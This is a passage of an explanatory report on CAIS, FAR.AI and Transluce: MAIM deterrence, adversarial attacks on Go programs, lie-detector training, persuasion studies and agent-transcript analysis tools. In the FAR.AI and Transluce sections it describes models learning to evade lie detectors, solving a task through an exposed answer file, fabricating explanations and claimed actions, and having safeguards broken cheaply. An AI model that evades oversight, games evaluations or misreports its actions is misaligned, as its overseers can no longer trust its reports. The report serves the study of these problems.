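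They begin with a state that makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence first. If the state keeps control of the system, it may gain a decisive military advantage over its rivals, and if it loses control, the system endangers everyone. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

They also have the means. They could start with spying, then corrupt a training run through a covert cyberattack, then attack power supplies openly and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. These facilities are large and vulnerable, and wrecking a project is much easier than completing one. A government that knows this should expect its attempt to fail, so it has less reason to begin. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the major AI powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on how a conflict would escalate, building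 data centers away from cities and finding ways to verify what the other side is doing.

The strategy has three parts: deterrence, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and strengthening a country's economy and armed forces through AI, for example by making more chips at home.

Critics, including researchers at RAND and MIRI, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A government can detect a missile launch within minutes, but it may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence. Some progress comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph, and a developer can spread training across several sites. Without a clear threshold for acting, a government could attack a harmless project or wait until it is too late.

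The timing of the violence is also different. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, so if deterrence works, nobody strikes. MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a country that has only trained a model. If that country has nuclear weapons, its rival may not dare to bomb a data center, and the threat won't deter anyone who doesn't believe it. Fear of sabotage could also lead governments to hide and fortify their projects, which would make the first problem worse.

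Hendrycks has replied that states will have reasons to sabotage one another with or without a doctrine, and that it is safer to have rules. This is a fair defense of agreeing on limits and verification, but a weaker one of the claim that deterrence already works. Deterrence works only if governments can see the danger in time and their rivals believe they would act.

### Advising the companies

Since 2023 Hendrycks has also been a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He took the job soon after CAIS warned in its newsletter that a new Musk company would probably increase competition and leave less time for safety. According to TIME, his recruitment began when he emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask about the company's approach to safety.

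He told TIME that he still considered competition the largest risk factor. But he expected Musk's money to make xAI a leading developer with or without his own help, so he preferred to help make its systems as safe as possible. He said he held no shares in the company and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. In 2024 he began advising Scale AI for $12 a year. He still held both roles in October 2025, according to Observer.

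Hendrycks's income comes from CAIS, whose executive director earned $321,000 in 2024, according to Lucido. The token salaries therefore remove most of the financial conflict, but an adviser can still come to depend on access to a company and good relations with its owner. Hendrycks told Observer that Musk takes AI safety much more seriously than other AI executives do, and cited Musk's support for SB 1047. As an example of what advisers can achieve, he said that after xAI's chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks in 2025, the company added checks and delays before releasing updates.

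CAIS built *Humanity's Last Exam* and the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, whose founder co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Scale AI also sells the kind of testing that safety rules would make more valuable.

During the fight over SB 1047, critics argued that Hendrycks stood to profit from the bill because it would make developers hire auditors, and he held a stake in Gray Swan, which tests AI models for security weaknesses. He gave up the stake in the summer of 2024. This ended the conflict of interest, but only after critics had raised it and the bill was well advanced. He told TechCrunch that he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to show that their own motives were as pure.

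CheatBench is the best evidence on whether these ties have affected CAIS's research. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest rate of cheating, a result that an organization trying to protect xAI would be unlikely to publish. A model from Anthropic, which CAIS publicly attacked two months later, had the lowest rate.

### From a newsletter to a campaign

CAIS's public work had grown steadily by 2026. That year, its *AI Safety Newsletter #71* advertised a safety textbook and course, a dashboard of AI data, and an expert commentary platform called AI Frontiers. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, also from 2026, advertised jobs for an editor and a head of public engagement. The policy lead was already earning more than the best-paid research engineer in 2024, at $213,000 compared with $192,000, according to the Lucido figures.

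The Center for AI Safety's newsletter requires no technical background. Hendrycks co-wrote all twelve issues published between mid-June and late November 2026. The headlines were mostly about companies and governments, and covered topics such as the midterm elections and a voluntary accord between six AI companies and the White House. CheatBench appeared only in the subtitle of an issue whose headline was about the start of a dialogue on AI between the United States and China.

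On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. CAIS's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), says CAIS "joined" a coalition. But *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says CAIS led the effort, and *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also names it as the organizer.

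The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control while racing to build them first. Constantin lists three more detailed charges from CAIS:

- Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate.
- It has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

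The first two charges are well supported. Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, and the change to its safety policy is public. The lobbying charge, which concerns bills in California and New York, is more disputable. Anthropic asked for changes that narrowed SB 1047, but after legislators made many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It also endorsed SB 53 in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since set out what he thinks AI legislation should include.

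Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment from The National. The newspaper counted at least 80 prominent signers on the first day. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported more than 1,000 signers. Members of the public can sign *The MisAnthropic Statement* on its website, so the larger number is weaker evidence of expert opinion than the list of prominent signers. That list is unusually mixed, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the climate activist Bill McKibben, MIRI's president Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

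The campaign had no obvious effect on investors. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. CAIS also wanted to reach the company's staff and the public, and the size of the share sale doesn't show how they reacted.

Singling out Anthropic is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's argument that competition drives all developers to take risks. CAIS responds that Anthropic alone trades on a reputation for safety, and it acknowledges in the statement's introduction that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. This response explains why Anthropic deserves criticism for hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than xAI. Hendrycks's role at a competitor also gave critics an obvious reason to question the choice.

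Other safety advocates have sometimes disagreed with CAIS too. In late 2026 it published a paper proposing that developers "neutralize" AI systems by removing any traits that might support a claim to rights. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called this a terrible mistake on many levels. He argued that neutralizing them would make the systems less capable and less well aligned, and would set them against people. He wrote that anyone who doesn't want AI systems with a claim to rights should consider not building them.

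### What the research contributed

Hendrycks was a recent graduate, but his benchmarks gave him standing with the companies he wanted to influence. AI developers were already using MMLU to compare their models when he asked their chief executives to sign the extinction statement. He also told TIME that his graduate research on safety had helped him get the xAI position.

He also gained some of his allies through research. Thomas Dietterich, his co-author on ImageNet-C, signed the statement against Anthropic, as did Babuschkin, who had left xAI by then. But Hendrycks did not know most of the prominent signers from building benchmarks. The campaign for SB 1047 had also produced allies, such as Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who signed the statement and had publicly supported the bill two years earlier.

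Hendrycks also uses measurement in his policy work. He told Observer that at xAI and Scale AI he tries to keep models below set danger thresholds and then make the thresholds stricter. He also measures political bias, for example by checking whether a chatbot only praises one politician and only criticizes an opponent. However, benchmarks cannot settle CAIS's main public claims. The 80% chance of catastrophe from an arms race is not based on a test score, and no test could establish whether a government would bomb a data center.

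Hendrycks's research training also doesn't explain why he took up advocacy. Scharfenberg traces Hendrycks's moral concerns to an evangelical childhood in Missouri, and his decision to work on AI safety to his undergraduate years in Chicago, partly under the influence of the career program 80,000 Hours. Both the concerns and the decision came before his time at Berkeley. Jacob Steinhardt had a similar research background but went on to build research tools at Transluce.

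## How did FAR.AI grow from a service for academics into a research institute?

FAR.AI started in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, a nonprofit that supplied engineers to AI safety researchers. By the end of 2023 it was running its own studies, a shared office and a series of workshops. It now also tests models for companies and governments. Its best-known research, on how to beat a superhuman Go program, continued work that Adam Gleave had begun as a doctoral student at Berkeley.

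### A technical team on loan

Ethan Perez, Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi announced the Fund for Alignment Research on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no good way to hire them, and that many capable programmers wanted to work on safety but had no way into the field. The fund would recruit, train and manage engineers and offer researchers "a technical team as a service". The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), by contrast, mostly hired people its partner labs had asked for.

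At first, the fund mostly supported the research of its own four leaders, three of them doctoral students and the fourth, Perez, a recent graduate of New York University. It was also trying out collaborations with the labs of Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge. Donations covered the cost, so researchers paid nothing, though the fund planned to charge heavy users at cost later. If requests exceeded what the team could handle, the leaders would favor the projects they found most promising. The fund therefore already had its own staff and research priorities, which made becoming an institute a smaller change than the word "service" suggests.

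The engineers were contractors who earned $50 to $100 an hour and worked at least 20 hours a week on contracts of six to twelve months. Some would write reliable versions of algorithms that learn from human feedback, and others would train language models on written comments or look for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The fund also wanted to hire freelance writers and designers, at $30 to $80 an hour, to help researchers explain their results.

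Perez had been raising money before the announcement. Open Philanthropy's grant of $425,800 came nine months earlier, in October 2021. Good Ventures lists a grant of the same size for the same four engineers, but names the recipient as the Language Model Safety Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $582,000 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn for the Language Model Safety Fund, with the charity Players Philanthropy Fund as the recipient. That charity was FAR.AI's fiscal sponsor for most of 2022, according to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*. The Language Model Safety Fund was almost certainly an earlier name for the same organization, so FAR.AI grew partly out of a project led by a New York University graduate.

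Karl Berzins, whom FAR.AI now calls a co-founder, was not one of the four leaders in July 2022, when the fund was still advertising for an operations manager. It incorporated as a separate charity that October, and by December 2023 Gleave was chief executive and Berzins chief operating officer, according to FAR.AI's *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). Berzins's profile doesn't give the date he joined. The co-founder title makes the most sense if FAR.AI counts its founding from around the time it incorporated rather than from Perez's first grant.

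### Research of its own

By the end of 2023, FAR.AI described itself as an "incubator and accelerator" for AI safety research. It did most of its research in-house and chose projects that were too large for a single academic but of little commercial interest. It planned to explore many ideas quickly and expand the best ones.

FAR.AI was still small, with the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff, made up of five technical staff, three operations staff, two executives and a small communications team. With outside collaborators, they had produced 13 papers and set up a computing cluster, which partner organizations could also use.

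FAR.AI kept part of its service role, mainly through Perez, who had moved to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave $463,693 over 18 months for research he led on language models, and later gave $645,750 for projects by independent researchers he would mentor. In *4 different projects*, a funding request on the charitable grants site Manifund, FAR.AI was to administer money for computing. The request covered 11 full-time collaborators, eight from the MATS training program and three from Oxford, University College London and New York University. FAR.AI was handling money in that project for people it didn't employ, a role closer to BERI's than to that of the technical team in the 2022 announcement.

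Perez's side of the organization also produced one of its first widely noticed results, the Inverse Scaling Prize, an open competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, so exceptions may be signs of problems that more computing power won't fix. Entrants submitted 99 tasks, and the organizers selected 11, according to FAR.AI's profile of Tomek Korbak, a researcher who worked there with Perez.

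### From simulated robots to Go

Gleave began his line of research at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. According to the Foresight Institute, an Open Philanthropy fellowship funded his doctorate. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to defeat other robots in physical games. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from crossing a line.

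The researchers took a runner that already played well and froze it so that it could no longer learn. They then trained a new blocker against it by trial and error. The blocker learned to collapse on the ground in odd positions instead of blocking, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, so the odd poses were causing the falls. The blocker needed less than 3% as much training as the runner had received.

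The robots may simply not have been very good, so KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human, was a harder test. Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues described the attack on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022. Four of the six people who wrote the robot paper, including Russell, also worked on this one.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that looks ahead at how the game could continue. Its developers trained it mainly by having it play against itself.

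Wang and colleagues trained their attacker differently:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo and made the attacker play against it over and over. The attacker learned only from its own moves and was rewarded for winning.
2. When the attacker looked ahead, it did not assume that its opponent would find the best reply. It asked KataGo's own network what KataGo would play. It could see the network's answers for any position but not its internal numbers.
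3. The attacker began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched further ahead.

This training rewards the attacker for finding positions that one particular opponent misjudges. It doesn't reward playing well in general, and amateurs can easily beat the resulting program.

The first attacker won by exploiting the scoring rules. It claimed a small corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed, which ended the game before it had removed those stones. Human players would agree that the stones were dead, but the computer rules in use kept the territory around them from counting for KataGo. Many Go players found this win unconvincing. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it would not pass too early, and trained a new attacker.

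The second attacker found a real weakness by letting KataGo surround one of the attacker's groups with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. The ring can be captured like any other group, but KataGo keeps rating it as safe and plays elsewhere until it's too late to save it. The attacker was trained with about 14% as much computing as KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games at settings where KataGo is superhuman. One plausible explanation for this misjudgment is that KataGo's network learned a way of checking whether stones are safe that fails when they form a loop.

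People can use the same strategy, which FAR.AI's *News* page describes as simple enough for humans to understand. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player on the research team, used it without computer help to beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine now heads technology for FAR.AI's work on frontier safety.

### Could anyone fix KataGo?

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues at FAR.AI and elsewhere tried the obvious remedy of showing KataGo the trick and training it to respond. They also tried two other defenses, then trained new attackers against each of the three.

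| Defense | How it worked | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks | KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training | 91% |
| Repeated rounds | Researchers trained a defender against an attacker, then a new attacker against that defender, for nine rounds | 81% |
| A different kind of network | Researchers trained a new Go program using a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's | 78% |

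The first two defenses did protect KataGo against attacks it had already seen. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so KataGo had learned to recognize examples of the trick without learning to recognize the trick in general. The result for the new network suggests that the flaw is not caused by a quirk of KataGo's design.

The attack on KataGo may matter less outside Go. The attackers had an unusually easy job because they could play millions of games against the same opponent, which never adapted. A company can watch for misuse of its model and change it after an attack. KataGo is also a poor guide to whether a particular language model will fail.

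But Go also helps the defender, because the rules are fixed, winning and losing are clear, and the defending program was much better than any human. If researchers can't secure a program under those conditions, high average performance is weak evidence that a system will hold up against someone searching for its worst case. FAR.AI found something similar in language models in 2024. According to its *All Publications* page, training models on attacks made them considerably more robust, but making them larger did not do so on its own.

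The same problem affects proposals to have one AI system supervise another. Developers who reward a model whenever a supervising system approves its answers also reward it for finding answers that the supervisor approves by mistake. This can happen even if the model has no intent to deceive.

### Lie detectors and persuasion

In 2025 Chris Cundy and Gleave tested a case of this problem in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. A lie detector is a small program that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is saying something it represents as false. Developers could use one during training to lower the reward for any answer it flags, but the model might then learn to lie in ways the detector misses.

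Cundy and Gleave built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They set up the rewards so that an undetected lie scored best and a detected one scored badly. They also included a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training then tries to maximize

reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two models' answers are, and β sets how much that difference costs.

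The results depended heavily on the training method. In one method, the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores, so it has many chances to find a lie that escapes detection. With a weak detector and a small penalty, models trained this way were deceptive more than 85% of the time. They became honest when the detector caught enough lies or the penalty was large enough. In another method, the model learns only from answers collected beforehand. This kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors.

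This result is more hopeful than the one in Go because it identifies conditions under which the supervisor succeeds, though those conditions may be hard to guarantee. According to *News*, a June 2026 follow-up on two model families, Llama and Qwen, found that undetected deception fell as models grew, but only if the detector had been trained on the kind of material the model was learning from. A developer can check this for a known task, but less easily for unexpected situations.

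FAR.AI also studies persuasion, which is further from Gleave's doctoral work. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran three experiments with about 2,700 Americans. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory.

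The researchers first tested a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. It raised belief in conspiracies when arguing for them about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, had similar effects. Participants also rated the model that argued for a conspiracy more favorably than the one that argued against it.

More encouragingly, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs, and telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Developers can easily apply the second remedy, but it doesn't stop a user who controls the model's instructions and wants to mislead people. The participants had also started out unsure, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who already hold firm views.

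These experiments measured whether a model can persuade, but FAR.AI also has a benchmark that measures whether a model will try to persuade someone when asked. A second model judges whether it made the attempt. When FAR.AI reran the test on newer models in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalization, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The gap between companies suggests that the behavior depends on developers' choices and doesn't follow inevitably from a model's ability.

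### An office and a calendar of events

FAR.AI does much besides research. In March 2023 it opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in downtown Berkeley for people working on AI safety. By December the office had about 40 members, including staff from MATS and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. FAR.AI also holds a weekly seminar there. The location keeps FAR.AI's staff near UC Berkeley, but members don't need a connection to the university.

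The Alignment Workshops are aimed more directly at academics. They introduce machine-learning researchers to safety problems and possible collaborators. FAR.AI has often held them just before NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, when many of those researchers are already in town. The December 2023 workshop in New Orleans had 149 participants (Tan, 2024, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*). More than 300 people came to San Diego in December 2025 and more than 200 to London in March 2026, and FAR.AI held another workshop in Seoul later that year. Attendance shows that established researchers are interested, but not how many changed what they work on.

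Philanthropy pays for much of this. In April 2024 Open Philanthropy awarded FAR.AI $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach (*FAR AI — AI Field Building*). The events have since expanded to include policymakers. More than 200 people attended a Washington conference on technical tools for AI policy in March 2026, and that September FAR.AI convened United Nations officials, AI developers and counterterrorism experts in New York.

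FAR.AI has also helped start another organization, the Safe AI Forum. In October 2023, FAR.AI ran the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, with Russell's center and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions. Russell and three other scientists convened it. The Safe AI Forum, which now runs the dialogues, began as a project under FAR.AI's legal and financial sponsorship and became an independent nonprofit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. Players Philanthropy Fund had sponsored FAR.AI in the same way three years earlier.

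### Growth, and a turn toward adoption

Donors committed more than $30 million to FAR.AI during 2025, about seventy times Perez's first grant. The main donors were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The figure measures commitments, which may cover several years, rather than annual income.

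FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year of January 2026. It also planned a technical governance team and fellowships for at least 20 people a year. It is unclear whether the research team has doubled. The jobs site Built In lists 41 employees, but that includes everyone from engineers to event staff. In 2023, a little over 40% of FAR.AI's staff were technical. The same share of 41 would be about 18 people, well short of the target, although the mix of staff may have changed a great deal since.

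FAR.AI now calls itself an "AI security research and adoption non-profit". Its leaders plan to develop ideas in-house, encourage outside researchers to build on them, test the most promising ones on models close to the frontier, and then help developers and governments put them into practice. The word "security" reflects the institute's research, much of which now examines whether people can get around the safeguards on commercial models.

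FAR.AI's clients include a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which chose it in February 2026 to lead a group of organizations studying whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To support the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, FAR.AI will describe how such misuse might happen, build benchmarks for it and assess leading models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has worked on similar benchmarks. The two organizations held a workshop together in 2026 on verifying AI systems, and Bri Treece, who has served as CAIS's chief operating officer, sits on FAR.AI's board.

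FAR.AI also uses publicity to pressure developers. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how well their safeguards resist attack. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests, while testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. With the ranking, it published a minimum standard that includes only defenses some developers already use, so a company that falls short can't easily call the standard impractical.

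Some of the companies on such a ranking could also be FAR.AI's customers. In 2022, the fund gave researchers its services for free, but FAR.AI now generally charges for-profit developers market rates so that donations don't subsidize them. To protect its independence, it limits income from these companies, and from charities acting on their behalf, to 10% of its yearly revenue. FAR.AI does not say whether this limit covers grants from the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

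FAR.AI also refuses any contract that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models. It signs confidentiality agreements to test unreleased models, though, and often can't discuss the results. These tests happen while a developer can still delay a release, and because they are confidential, outsiders have little way to judge whether FAR.AI's advice changes what companies do.

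## What does Transluce do, and how is it tied to Berkeley?

Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds AI systems to examine other AI systems. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and Sarah Schwettmann of MIT launched it in October 2024. It publishes analysis software, tests of commercial models and proposed rules for outside evaluators. Its main tie to Berkeley is Steinhardt, who began working on the lab's central idea at the university and kept his professorship after the launch.

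### The case for outside judges

In the letter that launched Transluce, Steinhardt and Schwettmann argued that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because they also have commercial priorities, so outsiders need their own tools for judging models. The founders wanted these tools to be open so that anyone could check them for mistakes. They planned to try the tools on open-weight models, which anyone can download, before working with companies and governments.

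The tools also have to handle a lot of material. A model's internal activity produces megabytes of numbers, the possible prompts are practically endless, and the training data is about the size of the internet. The founders' answer is to train AI to search this material and explain it to people. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Schwettmann described specialized "oversight agents" as a way to keep pace with fast-improving models. Each agent only has to be better than people at one job, such as spotting odd behavior in thousands of records.

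Many people outside Transluce share its concern about conflicts of interest. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticized companies for writing their own tests and grading themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, gives outsiders a smaller role. In its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, outside assessments confirm or supplement a developer's own work "where appropriate", so the developer remains the main judge.

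Open tools are easier to check for errors but also easier to train models against. One reader of the launch letter objected that the public will game any metric it has access to, whereas an evaluator who runs a test as a service at least knows how many times a company has tried it. FAR.AI's experiments with lie detectors support this concern, since models trained against a weak detector sometimes learned to evade it.

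Another reader asked how the tools would work on models whose weights are secret. Docent needs only a record of what an AI agent did. Investigator agents learn from the probabilities a model gives to its answers, which companies don't always reveal. Concept decoders need the model's internal activity, so its developer would have to cooperate.

### Docent: reading what agents did

An agent's transcript contains the messages, commands and results from a task. A single one can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to Steinhardt's short overview, *Analyzing long agent transcripts Docent*. Docent takes in these transcripts, along with the correct solutions if the user has them. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, describe four ways to use it:

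- **Summarize.** A language model lists the agent's main steps, mistakes and surprises.
- **Search.** The user asks a question in plain language, such as whether the agent ever did anything irrelevant to its task, and a language model checks every transcript.
- **Cluster.** A large model proposes categories for the search results, and a smaller one sorts the results into them.
- **Intervene.** The user returns to a saved point in a run, changes something, and lets the agent continue from there.

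The researchers' main example was InterCode, a set of beginners' hacking exercises in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a success rate of 68.6% across 79 tasks, with five attempts at each. The researchers used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck, and many involved missing software. After they installed the software and turned on internet access, GPT-4o's success rate rose to 78%.

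GPT-4o still failed eleven tasks on all five attempts. The researchers checked these by hand and found that four were broken. The agent solved five of the other seven when the researchers gave it hints or made small edits to its work. InterCode's original score had therefore understated GPT-4o's ability.

Docent also found an error in the other direction. On Cybench, a harder set of hacking exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved one task by reading the answer in an exposed setup file. Once the researchers removed the answer, the model failed all ten attempts. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will help with harmful requests, Claude refused to plagiarize a story after an error message revealed a folder called "harmful_tools". It stopped refusing when the researchers renamed the folder. This is only one case, but it suggests that a refusal in a safety test can depend on clues about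 the test.

None of these examples shows how often Docent is right. Meng and colleagues warned that its summaries often contained false positives. They proposed a benchmark to measure precision (the share of reported problems that are real) and recall (the share of real problems that Docent reports), but gave no figure for either.

The software has since become more systematic. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a version in which a model judges each transcript separately against written criteria, and a later step groups the results. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes an addition that investigates a whole collection of runs and writes a report citing the runs behind each claim. Readers can use the citations to catch false positives more quickly, but not to find problems that Docent missed.

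Docent can still help explain why a model got a particular score. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a recruiting page from the mathematics video channel, describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on a test of computer tasks. Docent traced the drop to time limits, which the instructions didn't mention. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one.

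### Investigator agents: searching for rare behavior

Docent can only find behavior that is already in a transcript. An investigator agent starts with a description of some behavior and looks for prompts that would produce it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained their investigators in four steps:

1. They gave a target model a large number of prompts and saved its answers.
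2. They reversed the pairs, and trained the investigator to work out the prompt from the answer.
3. They had the investigator propose several prompts for each answer, and trained it to prefer those that made the target more likely to give that answer.
4. They repeated the third step with a penalty for strategies the investigator had already used. Without the penalty, it tended to just tell the target to repeat the wanted words.

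In symbols, the training tries to maximize

E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁H(p_θ) − β₂H(p_θ, p_m)

where x is the prompt, y the wanted answer, p_m the target model and p_θ the investigator. The first term is high when the prompts make the wanted answer likely. H(p_θ), the entropy, is high when the investigator's prompts are varied. H(p_θ, p_m), the cross-entropy, is high when the target model finds the prompts improbable, so subtracting it discourages gibberish. The two β values set how much variety and readability count.

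When searching for prompts that elicit a general kind of behavior, the researchers split the work into two steps. One model writes an answer that fits a description of the behavior, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that would lead the target to give such an answer. A third model, the verifier, judges whether the target's actual answer fits the description. The resulting prompt is in ordinary language, so a person can read and try it.

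Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. With 25 tries at each target, the investigators got it to support 85% of 3,600 common misconceptions, such as the idea that red makes bulls angry, and to show 81% of 3,804 disturbing behaviors adapted from a manual of mental disorders. An investigator that had completed only the first two steps reached about 82% and 76%, so most of the success came from learning to work backward from answers to prompts.

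These figures measure how often a trained searcher with 25 tries can find a prompt that works. They don't mean that Llama misleads its users 85% of the time. The test also counts some harmless answers. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is written in the voice of someone bitten by a vampire, and the model continues the story. The test counts this as support for the belief that vampire bites turn people into vampires, although most readers would call it fiction. Llama-3.1 8B was also both the target and the verifier, so it judged its own answers.

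Very rare behavior is harder to find because the investigator almost never succeeds, so it has little to learn from. Schwettmann explains that Transluce added another model that proposes answers showing the behavior. The researchers can then estimate how close a prompt brings the target to such an answer and give the investigator partial credit for near misses. The estimate, called the propensity bound or PRBO, is a lower bound, so the true tendency should be at least as strong. According to 3Blue1Brown, investigators trained this way on several open-weight models found some that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. A developer would want to know about this even if it happened only once in many thousands of conversations.

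### Concept decoders: reading a model's internal activity

A predictive concept decoder is designed to answer questions about a model using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The answers may reveal things the model gets wrong or leaves out when asked directly. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a two-part decoder for Llama-3.1 8B.

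The encoder has a list of 32,768 learned "concepts", each of which is a direction in the space of possible activations. For each token, it measures how strongly the activations point in each direction, keeps the 16 strongest and discards the rest. If a is the activations, the encoder passes on

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

where W_enc, W_emb and b are numbers learned in training and TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero. The decoder, a slightly modified copy of Llama, receives only these concepts and a question in plain language. The encoder never sees the question, so it has to keep information that is useful for many different questions.

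For training, the researchers first split web text into passages of three 16-token pieces. Llama processes the first two, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder learns to predict the third. This step needs no human labels. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about a user, such as whether the user is married. Separate software writes a short description of each concept, so a person can check which concepts contributed to an answer.

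In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama for a very large prime number and gave it a "top-secret" hint containing the answer. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to respond with a clever but made-up calculation. Decoders reading its activations revealed the hint much more often than Llama did. But the researchers had removed the 16-concept limit from the most successful decoder, so a person could no longer trace its answers to a short list of concepts.

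The decoder also did better on average than direct questioning at recognizing that someone had tricked Llama into a harmful answer, though results varied a lot by type of trick. On one type, the decoder succeeded half the time while every other method stayed below 30%. On another, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

The decoder's explanations need more caution. Llama usually gives user safety as its reason for refusing harmful requests, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues support the decoder's explanation with their finding that a concept related to legal matters was among the strongest in 48 of 50 cases. But the description of that concept also includes full stops and references to future events, so it may be active in much ordinary text. The researchers acknowledge that directly testing why a model refused is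 difficult.

Their evidence about arithmetic is better. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time when asked what else the model was considering. In earlier work, researchers found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake, which is evidence that those neurons helped cause it.

With more training, the method's concepts became easier to interpret at first, but progress had started to level off by about 100 million tokens. An older technique, the sparse autoencoder, went on to produce more interpretable concepts when it could use 50 at a time. All of these tests used one small model.

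### What Transluce found in o3

Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. In the lab's best-known finding, the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. TechCrunch reported one exchange in which o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT, which it could not do. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists the investigation among the uses of the lab's software.

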